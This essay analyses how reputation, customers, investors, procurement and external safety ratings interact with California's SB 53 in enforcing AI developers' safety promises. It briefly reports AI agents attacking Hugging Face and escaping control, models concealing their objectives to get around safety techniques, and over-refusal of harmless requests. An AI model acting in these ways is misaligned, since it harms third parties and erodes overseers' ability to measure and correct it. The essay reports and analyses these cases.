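Gilson and colleagues found much more experimental evidence that formal terms displace informal ones than that they support them, but some results point the other way. In *Order with Some Law* (2004), Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger varied how likely people were to trade with each other again and how much a contract cost them. Contracts that enforced the checkable parts of a deal made people more likely to honor the parts no contract could cover. The effect was largest when people were unlikely to trade again, because the threat of lost business was weak.

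Companies also seem to combine formal contracts with informal trust. Poppo and Zenger, in *Do formal contracts and relational governance function as substitutes or complements?*, studied a sample of deals in which firms bought information services from outside suppliers. Managers who wrote more customized contracts also relied more on cooperation and mutual trust, and using both was associated with better results. This does not establish that the contracts caused the trust, since managers may have put more of both into the deals they cared about, or good managers may be better at both.

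*The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* avoids that problem, because Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) controlled both trust and enforcement in the laboratory. Seven employers and ten workers traded for 15 periods. Employers first saw examples of earlier workers who had either repaid good wages with hard work or taken advantage of them, which raised or lowered the employers' trust. Under the weakest enforcement, employers could break their wage promises and couldn't identify workers from one period to the next. A middle setting made the promised wage binding. The strongest also gave workers fixed identification numbers, so that employers could offer good wages to those who had earned them.

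Better enforcement brought a large gain when employers started out trusting, but little or none when they started out distrustful. Binding wages alone did not sustain the benefit of trust. Trusting employers paid well at first, but too many workers did the minimum, and wages fell back. The benefit lasted only when employers could also track individual workers, and then at least until workers saw the end of the experiment approaching.

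If Bartling and colleagues are right, legal duties help most where people already reward good conduct and can look up who has behaved well. That is a reason to expect little from a fine alone. The risk summaries that SB 53 requires developers to publish may do more for informal enforcement than the $1 million penalty.

### What the theory predicts

The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy showed in 1994 that improving the formal terms of a deal can destroy the informal ones. A good formal contract gives people something to fall back on if the relationship collapses, so they have less to lose by breaking an informal promise.

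Suppose the developer in the example earns $1 billion a year while people trust it and $900 million once they don't, which gives the yearly loss of $100 million. The state then starts inspecting every model. Some customers who no longer believe the developer now stay because they believe the inspector, so its income after a lapse falls only to $950 million. The yearly loss halves, and the expected loss from breaking the precise clause drops from $486 million to $243 million, below the $400 million gain. The developer therefore breaks a promise it would have kept without the inspections. This does considerable harm unless the inspectors check everything the promise covered.

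SB 53 is probably too weak to reduce informal pressure in this way. ARI complains that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and sets no minimum for what a developer must promise. A distrusted company therefore could not reassure customers by pointing to the law. Illinois's compulsory audits, which begin in 2028, may reassure them more. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also found cases in which formal and informal agreements work only in combination.

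In a related 1998 result, Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed that when a contract cannot cover some important conduct, the parties may do better to leave other conduct open too, even if they could have specified it. For example, a buyer that commits to a fixed volume of orders can no longer cut its orders when quality slips. By the same logic, a hospital group or government agency that agreed to treat compliance with SB 53 as proof of adequate safety would give up its own means of punishing a developer that complied with the law but was still careless.

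The legal scholar Robert Scott argued in 2003 that businesses often leave agreements indefinite on purpose. Gilson and colleagues, including Scott, draw on that work to argue that informal enforcement, when it works, is cheaper and better than formal enforcement. The parties don't have to pay lawyers to prove what both already know, and they can make promises whose fulfillment they could recognize but never prove. Even a selfish party may cooperate if it thinks the other side might be fair-minded. This is the best theoretical defense of a phrase like "appropriate safeguards", but the businesses Scott studied chose vague terms together, whereas an AI developer chooses them alone and the public may have preferred a specific number.

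Gilson and colleagues argue that heavy sanctions do harm because they make conduct harder to interpret. A partner's performance under the threat of ruinous damages reveals little about whether it is trustworthy. Proposing such damages may also suggest that the proposer expects cheating, or would cheat if it could. And under ordinary contract law, only one side counts as the party in breach, and that side owes damages and may forfeit benefits it has already earned. A company that admits it is having trouble and asks to change the terms may therefore give its partner a legal case against it, so each side avoids the frank requests that would have let the other show good faith.

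A formal term with no sanction avoids this difficulty, and *Formal Contracts without Courts* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2015) uses a mathematical model to show that such a term can still be useful. In the model, a customer pays a supplier for a risky project and cannot see how hard the supplier works. If the project fails, the customer has to stop buying for a while, even though the supplier may only have been unlucky, because otherwise the supplier would have no reason to make an effort. Those lost sales hurt both firms, so they sign a contract listing minor duties, such as regular progress reports, that a diligent supplier is more likely to carry out. No court will ever enforce the contract. After a failure, the customer's best policy is to forgive a supplier that carried out the duties and never deal again with one that didn't.

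Suppose an AI system causes a serious incident, and outsiders think it equally likely that the developer was careful or careless. Careful developers publish a legally required risk summary 90% of the time, and careless ones 40%. If the summary is missing, the chance that this developer was careless rises to 86%. If it was published, the chance falls to 31%. Outsiders who punish only when the summary is missing are therefore less likely to punish a careful developer, even if the state never imposes a fine.

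### From students and parents to large companies

Most of this evidence concerns individuals acting for themselves, often for small stakes. The students in the contract game, for example, earned about $15 each. Gilson and colleagues warn that the analysis gets much more complicated when an employee decides on behalf of a firm. They also say that scholars are far from understanding how motives such as fairness work inside institutions.

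Explanations that rely on guilt or goodwill probably apply least well to frontier developers. Their decisions to release models pass through lawyers, executives and investors who would have weighed the consequences of breaking a promise before SB 53 existed, so a fine wouldn't replace a sense of moral duty with calculation. Individual researchers may be more like the Haifa parents. If the legal department tells them a shortcut is within the rules, they could drop an objection they would otherwise have raised.

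Explanations based on information don't depend on guilt. A company can learn from a small fine how little the state will do, and a customer can become less careful because a law exists. A missed filing can reveal that a developer is careless. These effects should apply to large companies about as well as to parents, and perhaps better, since companies pay people to study laws and penalties.

The evidence from paired firms has a different limitation. Each customer in the information-services deals had one supplier, knew what it had asked for and could take its business elsewhere. The public isn't in that position with an AI developer, so formal terms that help two firms trust each other won't necessarily help the public unless a capable outsider uses them on the public's behalf.

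### Price, signal or silence

SB 53 could affect informal enforcement in three main ways.

Developers might treat the penalty as a price. The day-care fine was about 0.015% of an average Israeli's yearly pay, and SB 53's maximum is the same share of revenue for a company that takes in $6.7 billion a year. The expected price is even lower for a developer, because it knows it probably won't be caught, whereas the parents knew they would pay every time. AI companies' conduct has so far given little support to this account. OpenAI asked for stricter duties, which a company content to pay a trivial fine would have had no need to do, though OpenAI had other motives too.

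The law might instead make a lapse easier to condemn. Breaking the law is simpler to report and harder to dismiss than falling short of one's own policy, and a court's ruling would settle what a vague clause meant. Outsiders who had disagreed might then agree, raising *a*. But someone must first establish a violation, which is difficult when the developer can call its own wording ambiguous, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. A violation would be easier to establish when a required document is missing. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a risk summary with a new model, but incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't treat a missing one as a sign of carelessness.

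The signal can also help a developer. A California official said the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, and a company in that position can truthfully say it had no duty to file a report. People still criticized OpenAI, so having a law in force evidently had not stopped them from watching. But this was a single, conspicuous attack, and the public might pay less attention to a failure that was harder to see and that the state had declared lawful.

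Fear of liability might also make developers disclose less, an effect Gilson and colleagues expect from heavy sanctions. SB 53's sanctions are light, but they are high-powered in type because they apply to the substance of a developer's promises as well as to its reports. A detailed framework, or a candid account of where it failed, gives the attorney general more material for a case against the developer.

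This third effect has the most evidence so far, but that evidence is thin. It consists of Anthropic's decision to keep its fuller promises out of the document it published to comply with the law. A company trying to limit its liability would do this, but Anthropic may also have wanted one stable text for regulators and another it could revise freely. Anthropic went on publishing the fuller policy, so the decision limited what the state can enforce without hiding anything from the public.

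Even a modest loss of candor would weaken informal enforcement. In the invented example, the precise clause holds when outsiders have a 60% chance of seeing a lapse and fails when that chance drops below about 49%. Less disclosure by developers would probably also lower *q*, the chance of a penalty, along with *s*, because, as ARI points out, enforcing SB 53 depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

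## Reputation with customers, investors and governments

A company's reputation is what future trading partners infer from its past conduct. Customers who read about a developer's broken safety promise may decide that the developer is careless in general and insist on stricter contract terms. Investors may offer less for its shares, and a government may award its next contract to another company.

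These inferences depend partly on the law. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, points out that observers infer what a company is like from both its conduct and the legal penalty it expected. By that reasoning, a company that broke a rule despite the threat of ruinous damages looks more reckless than one that risked a small fine. A developer that violates SB 53 shows only that it was willing to risk $1 million, so outsiders may not learn much about it from the violation.

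Trading partners also have to care about the lapse, and they have more reason to care if it hurt them than if it hurt somebody else. Economists have measured how much this difference matters in other industries.

### What false accounts cost a company

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 firms that US authorities pursued for misreporting their finances from 1978 to 2002. Regulators fined only 47 of them. Fines and settlements of shareholder lawsuits together averaged $23.5 million per firm.

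To measure lost reputation, the economists added up the abnormal falls in each firm's share price, meaning those that movements in the wider market don't explain, on the days when news of its case came out. They then subtracted the losses due to investors expecting fines and settlements and correcting a price that false accounts had inflated. For example, if a firm overstated its assets by $10 and investors valued each dollar of assets at $1.50, its shares were overpriced by $15, and losing that $15 would not count as lost reputation.

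The 384 firms with complete data lost $152.5 billion in market value. Legal penalties account for $13.6 billion of this and the correction of inflated prices for $37.4 billion. That leaves about $101.5 billion in lost reputation, roughly seven and a half times the legal penalties.

The remainder overstates reputational losses because it includes the cost of investigations and new financial controls. A few huge frauds also dominate the totals, so the average loss was $397 million while the median was only $21 million. Still, reputational losses were larger at firms that relied more on promises no court would enforce, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts.

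### Polluters mostly paid the legal bill

In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found a very different result for companies that broke environmental laws. Their share prices also fell, but the loss in market value was about equal to the legal penalties, and it was greater when the penalties were larger. Investors seem to have expected little loss beyond the penalties themselves.

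The paper's sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with known penalties for 148, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova. The first report of an allegation cut a company's value by an average of 1.69% over two days. Where the penalties were known, the average fine or damages award was $13.2 million and the average cleanup bill was $93.6 million. Together these legal costs averaged 2.26% of a company's value, more than the average share price loss of 0.62%, so none of the loss was attributed to reputation. When cases that first became public at settlement were excluded, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, but that share was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

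An estimate this imprecise could hide a modest reputational penalty. But *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) replicated the result and again found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data. Flammer (2013) found that share prices fell significantly on news of environmental harm between 1980 and 2009. However, a price can fall because investors expect a fine, so this result doesn't contradict the others.

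### Harm to partners and harm to strangers

The most likely explanation for the difference is that accounting fraud hurts a company's own investors, while pollution mostly hurts people who never trade with it. A supplier that learns of a fraud has reason to doubt it will be paid, but customers who learn of a chemical spill can still buy the same product at the same price.

Fraud and pollution also differ, though, in that a fraud reveals dishonest managers, while a spill may be an accident. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) made a closer comparison by looking only at companies that Britain's financial regulator or its main stock exchange had punished between 2001 and early 2011. The two bodies then normally kept an investigation secret until they had finished it, and announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Private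 lawsuits seldom followed. Investors therefore learned almost everything on one day, whereas the American accounting cases lasted more than four years on average.

Armour and colleagues began with 341 announcements and kept 40 that involved listed companies, had not leaked and did not coincide with other important news. In 26 cases, companies had harmed their customers or investors, for instance by selling unsuitable financial products. Their shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days, after adjusting for the market. In the other 14 cases, companies had harmed third parties, for instance by neglecting checks against money laundering, and their shares rose by an average of 0.24%, which was not statistically significant.

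Fines and compensation came to 0.31% of company value in the first group and 0.19% in the second, a difference far too small to explain the gap. Subtracting these payments leaves a reputational loss of about 2.3% for companies that harmed customers or investors.

Fourteen cases is a small sample, and half of them were failures to report transactions properly, which few people outside finance would find shocking. A company whose product killed strangers might get a harsher response. The loss from harming customers also shrank to 1.32% when Armour and colleagues put back the cases they had excluded for leaks or unclear compensation, and it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in one of their two tests. But their result agrees with the environmental studies.

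A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties than for harm to customers and investors. SB 53 mainly addresses harm to third parties, but its penalties are small.

### Which AI failures would customers punish?

Applying these studies to AI requires dividing safety failures by who gets hurt. The assessments in this table are inferences, since the studies cover accounting, pollution and finance.

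| Failure | First victims | Likely pressure from trading partners |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes or leaks a customer's files | The customer | Strong |
| An agent breaks into an unrelated company | Strangers | Moderate, because customers may fear the same on their own networks |
| A model helps somebody make a biological weapon | Strangers | Weak, apart from the fear of lawsuits and regulation |
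| A developer misleads investors about its safety testing | Investors | Strong if the truth would have changed the share price |

AI differs most from pollution in the second row. Buyers learn little about the quality of a company's chemicals from a spill, but they do learn something about an agent if it escapes its developer's control. OpenAI's agents attacked a third party, Hugging Face, yet any business that had given similar agents access to its own systems had reason to worry.

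An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats the danger to investors as an ordinary operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and more access to real systems. He says a failure could bring legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or a loss of trust among business customers. Of these, only the loss of trust is purely reputational.

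Customers have little reason to punish a developer for weak safeguards against misuse. A customer that uses a model to write software loses nothing if the same model gives a terrorist useful advice about pathogens, unless an attack follows. It may even prefer weaker safeguards, because a cautious model sometimes refuses harmless requests. If an attack did follow, the customer might suffer along with everyone else, but buying from a competitor beforehand would not have protected it. By switching, it would have given up a product it liked, while the public shared any benefit from the pressure on the developer.

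If the British result carried over, a developer worth $500 billion would suffer a reputational loss of about $11.5 billion after a lapse that harmed customers, or 11,500 times SB 53's maximum penalty. Armour and colleagues found proportionally smaller losses at larger companies, so the figure could be much lower. The same study gives no reason to expect any reputational loss from a lapse that harmed only people who had no dealings with the developer.

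If customers reacted less strongly to a broken promise, their reaction might no longer be enough to deter a company from breaking it. In the invented example, the expected loss from breaking the precise clause was $486 million. If customers reacted a quarter as strongly because the lapse threatened somebody else, the expected loss would be about $122 million, far below the $400 million gain.

### Anthropic's share offering

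Anthropic should be unusually sensitive to what its customers think, since it sells mainly to businesses and has made safety central to its brand. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that enterprise customers made up about 80% of Anthropic's business and counted more than 1,000 customers that each spent over $1 million a year. Customers that large can afford to have someone review a safety report.

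In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result." These admissions help outsiders judge a safety framework that depends on such measurements. They also protect Anthropic, because an investor who has read the warning will find it hard to claim later that the company hid the problem.

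Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. The filing focuses on investors because an S-1 is meant to inform people who might buy shares. But the two kinds of risk overlap, since a listed developer that lies about its safety testing may also be deceiving its shareholders. The accounting evidence suggests that markets punish such deception severely. Going public could therefore make false statements about safety more expensive, but do little about careless conduct that the developer describes honestly.

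Insurers are trading partners too, and they might charge careless developers higher premiums. But Anthropic warned that a catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. An insurer that caps its payout has no financial reason to care about damage beyond the cap. Shareholders are in a similar position, since they can lose no more than they invested.

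Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic had expected investors to pay more for a company that made such sacrifices, it would have had good reason to advertise that willingness. But lawyers write much of any S-1 to a conventional pattern, so its tone is only weak evidence of what investors want.

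### How customers and investors behaved in 2026

If customers had left OpenAI in large numbers after the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic would have been well placed to gain. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz considers this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and writes that the company struggled that quarter compared with OpenAI and other competitors. He mainly blames the quality of the models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, worried about how long Anthropic kept data from its Fable model, and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

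The attack may still have hurt OpenAI, which might have grown even faster without it, and large customers often cannot switch suppliers within a quarter. But any harm was too small to outweigh the advantage of a better product. The complaint about data retention is also informative, because data retention affects customers directly.

The evidence on investors is thinner. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it first promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Investors plainly hadn't stopped funding it, since Mowshowitz reports that by late October it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand.

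Some investors may have cared about the broken promise but invested anyway because revenue was growing fast. Others may have welcomed the change, since a pause would have cost them money. Separating these effects would take an event study like those of accounting fraud. Such a study requires a developer whose shares were already trading when it changed its policy, and Anthropic had no public share price in February.

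A developer's share price also doesn't isolate investors' objections to a safety lapse. Suppose a developer weakens a safeguard and its shares rise by 2%. Investors might expect earlier sales to add 3% to the company's value and reputational damage to subtract 1%. The developer would then have a financial incentive to do it again, despite the damage to its reputation.

### When the government is the customer

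Governments ought to be better enforcers than private buyers, because they are supposed to care about people outside the contract. They also buy enough for developers to notice. A purchasing agency could make a contract conditional on the developer following its own safety framework, and end the contract over a breach that a prosecutor would struggle to prove.

In the most prominent procurement dispute of 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, because these could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company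 and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended, and that customers might delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra contractual protection. Private buyers could react this way without a view on autonomous weapons. For example, a business that sells to the government may want to avoid a supplier that the government has called a risk.

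The dispute concerned limits on how customers may use a model, which are separate from the promises in a safety framework. But it shows that a powerful customer can punish a developer for keeping a commitment as well as for breaking one. In the self-enforcement condition, a buyer's objection to a restriction increases the developer's gain from dropping it. Whether procurement strengthens safety promises therefore depends on what the government in office wants to buy.

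Anthropic's refusal may also have improved its reputation with other people. A company's promise is more believable after the company has lost federal business to keep it, as with Lincoln Electric's bonuses. The filing's warning suggests that Anthropic expected the losses to matter, though many of the risks that companies list in an S-1 never materialize.

### One reputation for the whole industry

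Customers and the public often can't tell careful developers from careless ones, so one company's accident may damage them all. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* argues that a pollution lawsuit against one company makes people who deal with its competitors suspect them of similar problems, because the companies use similar production processes. The competitors also see a greater risk of being sued themselves. Both give them reasons to improve. *Law enforcement spillover effects in the financial sector* distinguishes indiscriminate contagion, in which the whole industry suffers, from informed contagion, in which investors mark down only the firms that resemble the offender.

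Frontier developers train similar models by similar methods, so informed observers could reasonably suspect all of them after a serious failure at one. Each developer then has a stake in its competitors' safety and may press them to be careful. But shared blame weakens each developer's own incentive to be careful.

Suppose five equal developers share a reputation, and a precaution at one of them would cost $300 million and spare the industry an expected loss of $1 billion. The precaution is worthwhile for the group, but the developer that pays for it avoids only its own fifth of the loss, $200 million, so it does better to skip the precaution. The other four would gain $800 million between them by making it comply, though each would prefer to leave the monitoring and confrontation to the others.

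Shared blame also makes it harder for customers to punish anyone. Customers who conclude every developer is unsafe have no better supplier to switch to. They can stop using AI, but that also punishes the careful developers.

The chemical industry tried to solve this problem after 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and turned public opinion against the whole industry. In 1989 the American trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care, which required members to commit to codes of practice on safety and pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used federal data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies. The program had attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters, and its members reduced their pollution more slowly than nonmembers did.

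King and Lenox blame the lack of explicit sanctions. A company could benefit from the program's reputation while leaving the expensive improvements to others, and poor performers had the most to gain from doing so. Because the comparison measures emissions, it reveals little about whether members became better at preventing another Bhopal. It would also miss any improvement that the program inspired among nonmembers. Still, it gives little reason to hope that peer pressure alone will make companies keep vague promises.

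The safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul have the same weakness, since the signatories cannot fine or expel one another. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as accepting outside evaluators inside the company but rejecting any broader slowdown unless the whole industry joins. That position illustrates the free-rider problem, because a developer that slowed down alone would bear all the losses from its caution, while its competitors took its customers and shared the improvement in the industry's reputation.

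## External safety ratings

Companies in an industry share the blame for an accident when outsiders cannot tell the careful ones from the careless. Independent raters try to show which are which by scoring each company separately. For a rating to enforce a vague promise, the rater must find out what the company does, decide what the promise requires, and reach people who will act on the rating.

Restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles County go into the kitchen, deduct points for listed faults, and since 1998 have issued a letter grade that the restaurant posts where customers will see it. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose after the change and that customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness also fell by about 20%, which suggested that kitchens were cleaner and inspectors hadn't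 simply become more generous. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) overturned the finding on hospital admissions. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the letter grades were introduced, and illness then fell in other southern counties that had not changed their grading.

The health benefit is therefore doubtful even where inspectors have full access. AI raters have much less access because they cannot enter a developer's offices without an invitation. Developers also do not have to display their grades to customers.

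### Three ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest external safety rating. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety means readiness to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

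The table compares these results with the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the following winter edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
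| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F |

Small changes in a company's overall score mean little. If four experts grade a domain and one of them raises a company from C to C+, its overall score rises by about 0.01, which is as much as Anthropic's score changed between the last two editions. OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the scorecard and as a C+ in the accompanying text. The latest edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a lower score may partly reflect a harder assessment.

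SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Overall, Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

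Those scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. SaferAI therefore also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. This comparison helps judge vague promises, because a developer can hardly call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it.

The third rating covers earlier promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments that companies began making to the Biden administration in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Apple scored 13.3%, and the average was about 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They did second worst on rewarding outsiders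 who report flaws, with an average of 34%.

### What raters do with the word "appropriate"

xAI's framework states that the company has implemented "appropriate information security standards". The White House commitments call for keeping model weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The two phrases are about equally vague, but the raters handled them differently.

SaferAI gave xAI 0% for its security measures because xAI's framework did not explain what the standards involved. Amazon, which gave nearly three pages of detail and named encryption standards, scored highest at 74%. In effect, SaferAI asked whether a reader could tell from the document what the company would do.

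Wang and colleagues asked whether each company had published evidence of security practices for its model weights. Anthropic got the point for describing measures such as two-party controls, and Adobe did not because their search found nothing relevant. A company could earn the point without showing that its measures would stop a capable thief.

The Future of Life Institute's experts did not score such phrases separately. The institute says it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose enough. Any objection to xAI's wording would have counted toward the company's D grade for safety frameworks, along with complaints that nobody there had clear authority to make safety decisions.

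None of the three therefore shows whether the security was good enough, which a court would have to decide. SaferAI can press a company to write a better promise, and Wang and colleagues can press it to publish some evidence, but a company could satisfy both and still have inadequate security.

SaferAI's rating of OpenAI's promise of "robust and effective" safeguards has the same limit. OpenAI earned 75% for describing what its safeguards should achieve, including resistance to attempts to bypass them and detection of harmful use. On a separate criterion for numerical targets, no company scored above 10%. SaferAI's example of such a target is that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass the safeguards succeed. Outsiders could test a released model against that figure, so if a developer adopted it, a lapse would be easier to see and harder to dispute.

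SaferAI also gives less credit for "may" than for "will". Google DeepMind once promised that its safety cases (arguments that a model's risk is acceptable) "will be updated" through further testing. The next version said they "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI lowered the score, but Google DeepMind still received 75%, the highest of any company on that criterion.

### How often raters agree

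The White House study gives a rough idea of *a*, the chance that observers agree on what counts as a breach. Two researchers independently answered all 480 questions, one for each pairing of a company with an indicator, and agreed on 75.6% of them. If each had guessed yes or no at random, they would have agreed on about half. The researchers shared written criteria, which they refined as disagreements came up, so customers or journalists reading the original commitments would probably agree less often.

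Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The averages differ because Palantir's score is 0% in the text and 100% in the table of scores.

Different organizations have more room to disagree because they also choose what to measure. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper attributed 56% of the divergence to agencies measuring the same thing differently, 38% to their covering different things, and 6% to the weight they gave each category.

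Ratings of AI developers differ for similar reasons. SaferAI scored Meta above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also rated Google DeepMind above Meta. A developer can quote whichever rating suits it, and a customer who sees contradictory scores may ignore them all.

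SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute otherwise put the five leading American developers in the same order, with Anthropic first and xAI last. But the institute uses SaferAI's categories for grading frameworks and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, so the two ratings don't independently confirm each other.

### Good wording and good conduct

A company can write a strong promise and ignore it. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, yet xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded the specific capability thresholds for cyberattacks in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published the following month, no longer contained them.

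SaferAI accepts that it will underrate careful companies that publish little and overrate companies with impressive documents and poor follow-through. On 24 of its 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. Those companies may have better ideas, or they may promise more because their models are less capable and they are unlikely to have to act on the promises soon.

The White House study measures conduct more directly, but it relies on companies' own accounts. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company would control its own score. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when other conduct contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms makes some child abuse impossible to detect. Anthropic received full marks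 for watermarking audio and images because it made no models that produced them.

The Future of Life Institute uses the widest range of evidence, including independent tests of how released models behave, press reports and lawsuits. Its grades therefore depend partly on information that companies did not choose to publish. For most internal decisions, however, it must assume that companies' official reports are true.

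The institute also sends companies a survey. Five of the nine answered in 2026, and the institute published their answers in full. This is the clearest case of a rating producing disclosure, since the companies were replying to questions the rater asked. But companies could refuse, and xAI did so for the first time since the index began.

The institute tends to give low marks when it finds no evidence, as do Wang and colleagues. A company with good practices therefore gains by describing them. Secrecy can still be sensible, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each of the study's three questions about weight security, which suggests that others could disclose more.

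### Would a broken promise lower the grade?

In December 2025, the institute's experts gave Anthropic a C+ for its safety framework. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. In July 2026, the experts raised the grade to a B-.

The experts had noticed the change. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse it. But they were grading the whole framework, which they considered the most detailed of any company's. They credited its risk tiers and outside reviews, among other things. Those may be real improvements, but a reader who saw only the grade would conclude that Anthropic's promises had become stronger.

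Because the scores are averaged, a broken promise may barely affect a company's overall grade. If the experts weight the four indicators for safety frameworks equally, a broken promise that takes a company from a B to an F on one of them lowers its grade for the domain by 0.75 points, but its overall score by only 0.125. Neighboring letter grades are about 0.3 apart, so the overall letter might not change. A company could also make up the loss by publishing more in other areas.

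A list of individual promises would be better for enforcement. For each promise, a rater could record the original wording, any later change, and whether the company had kept it at each release. Customers could then see a single broken promise that an average might hide. Anthropic already publishes a page that matches its voluntary commitments to the actions it says it has taken, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. An outside rater would have to check the entries, because a company is unlikely to list its own breaches prominently.

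Ratings can also arrive too late. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index on June 3, 2026, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July. A rater that publishes twice a year can influence a company's general habits, but it may not judge a particular release until long after the company has earned money from it.

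### How companies respond to a bad rating

Evidence from other industries is moderately encouraging. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, studied several hundred companies that an agency had rated for socially responsible investors. Companies with poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others. Unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, a rating identifies the poor performers.

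But the improvement came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and those with cheap ways to improve. AI developers now face more regulation and have many inexpensive options, such as naming the person responsible for risk or publishing a missing policy. The institute's website advises each company on how to raise its score with "relatively modest effort". Delaying a profitable model takes more than that, so ratings are likely to change what developers write sooner than they change when developers release models.

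Under SB 53, a large developer that changes "may" to "will" to please a rater also takes on a duty that California can enforce. This gives developers a reason to hedge. SaferAI's scoring works against that incentive, but a company's lawyers may decide that a few extra points are not worth the legal risk.

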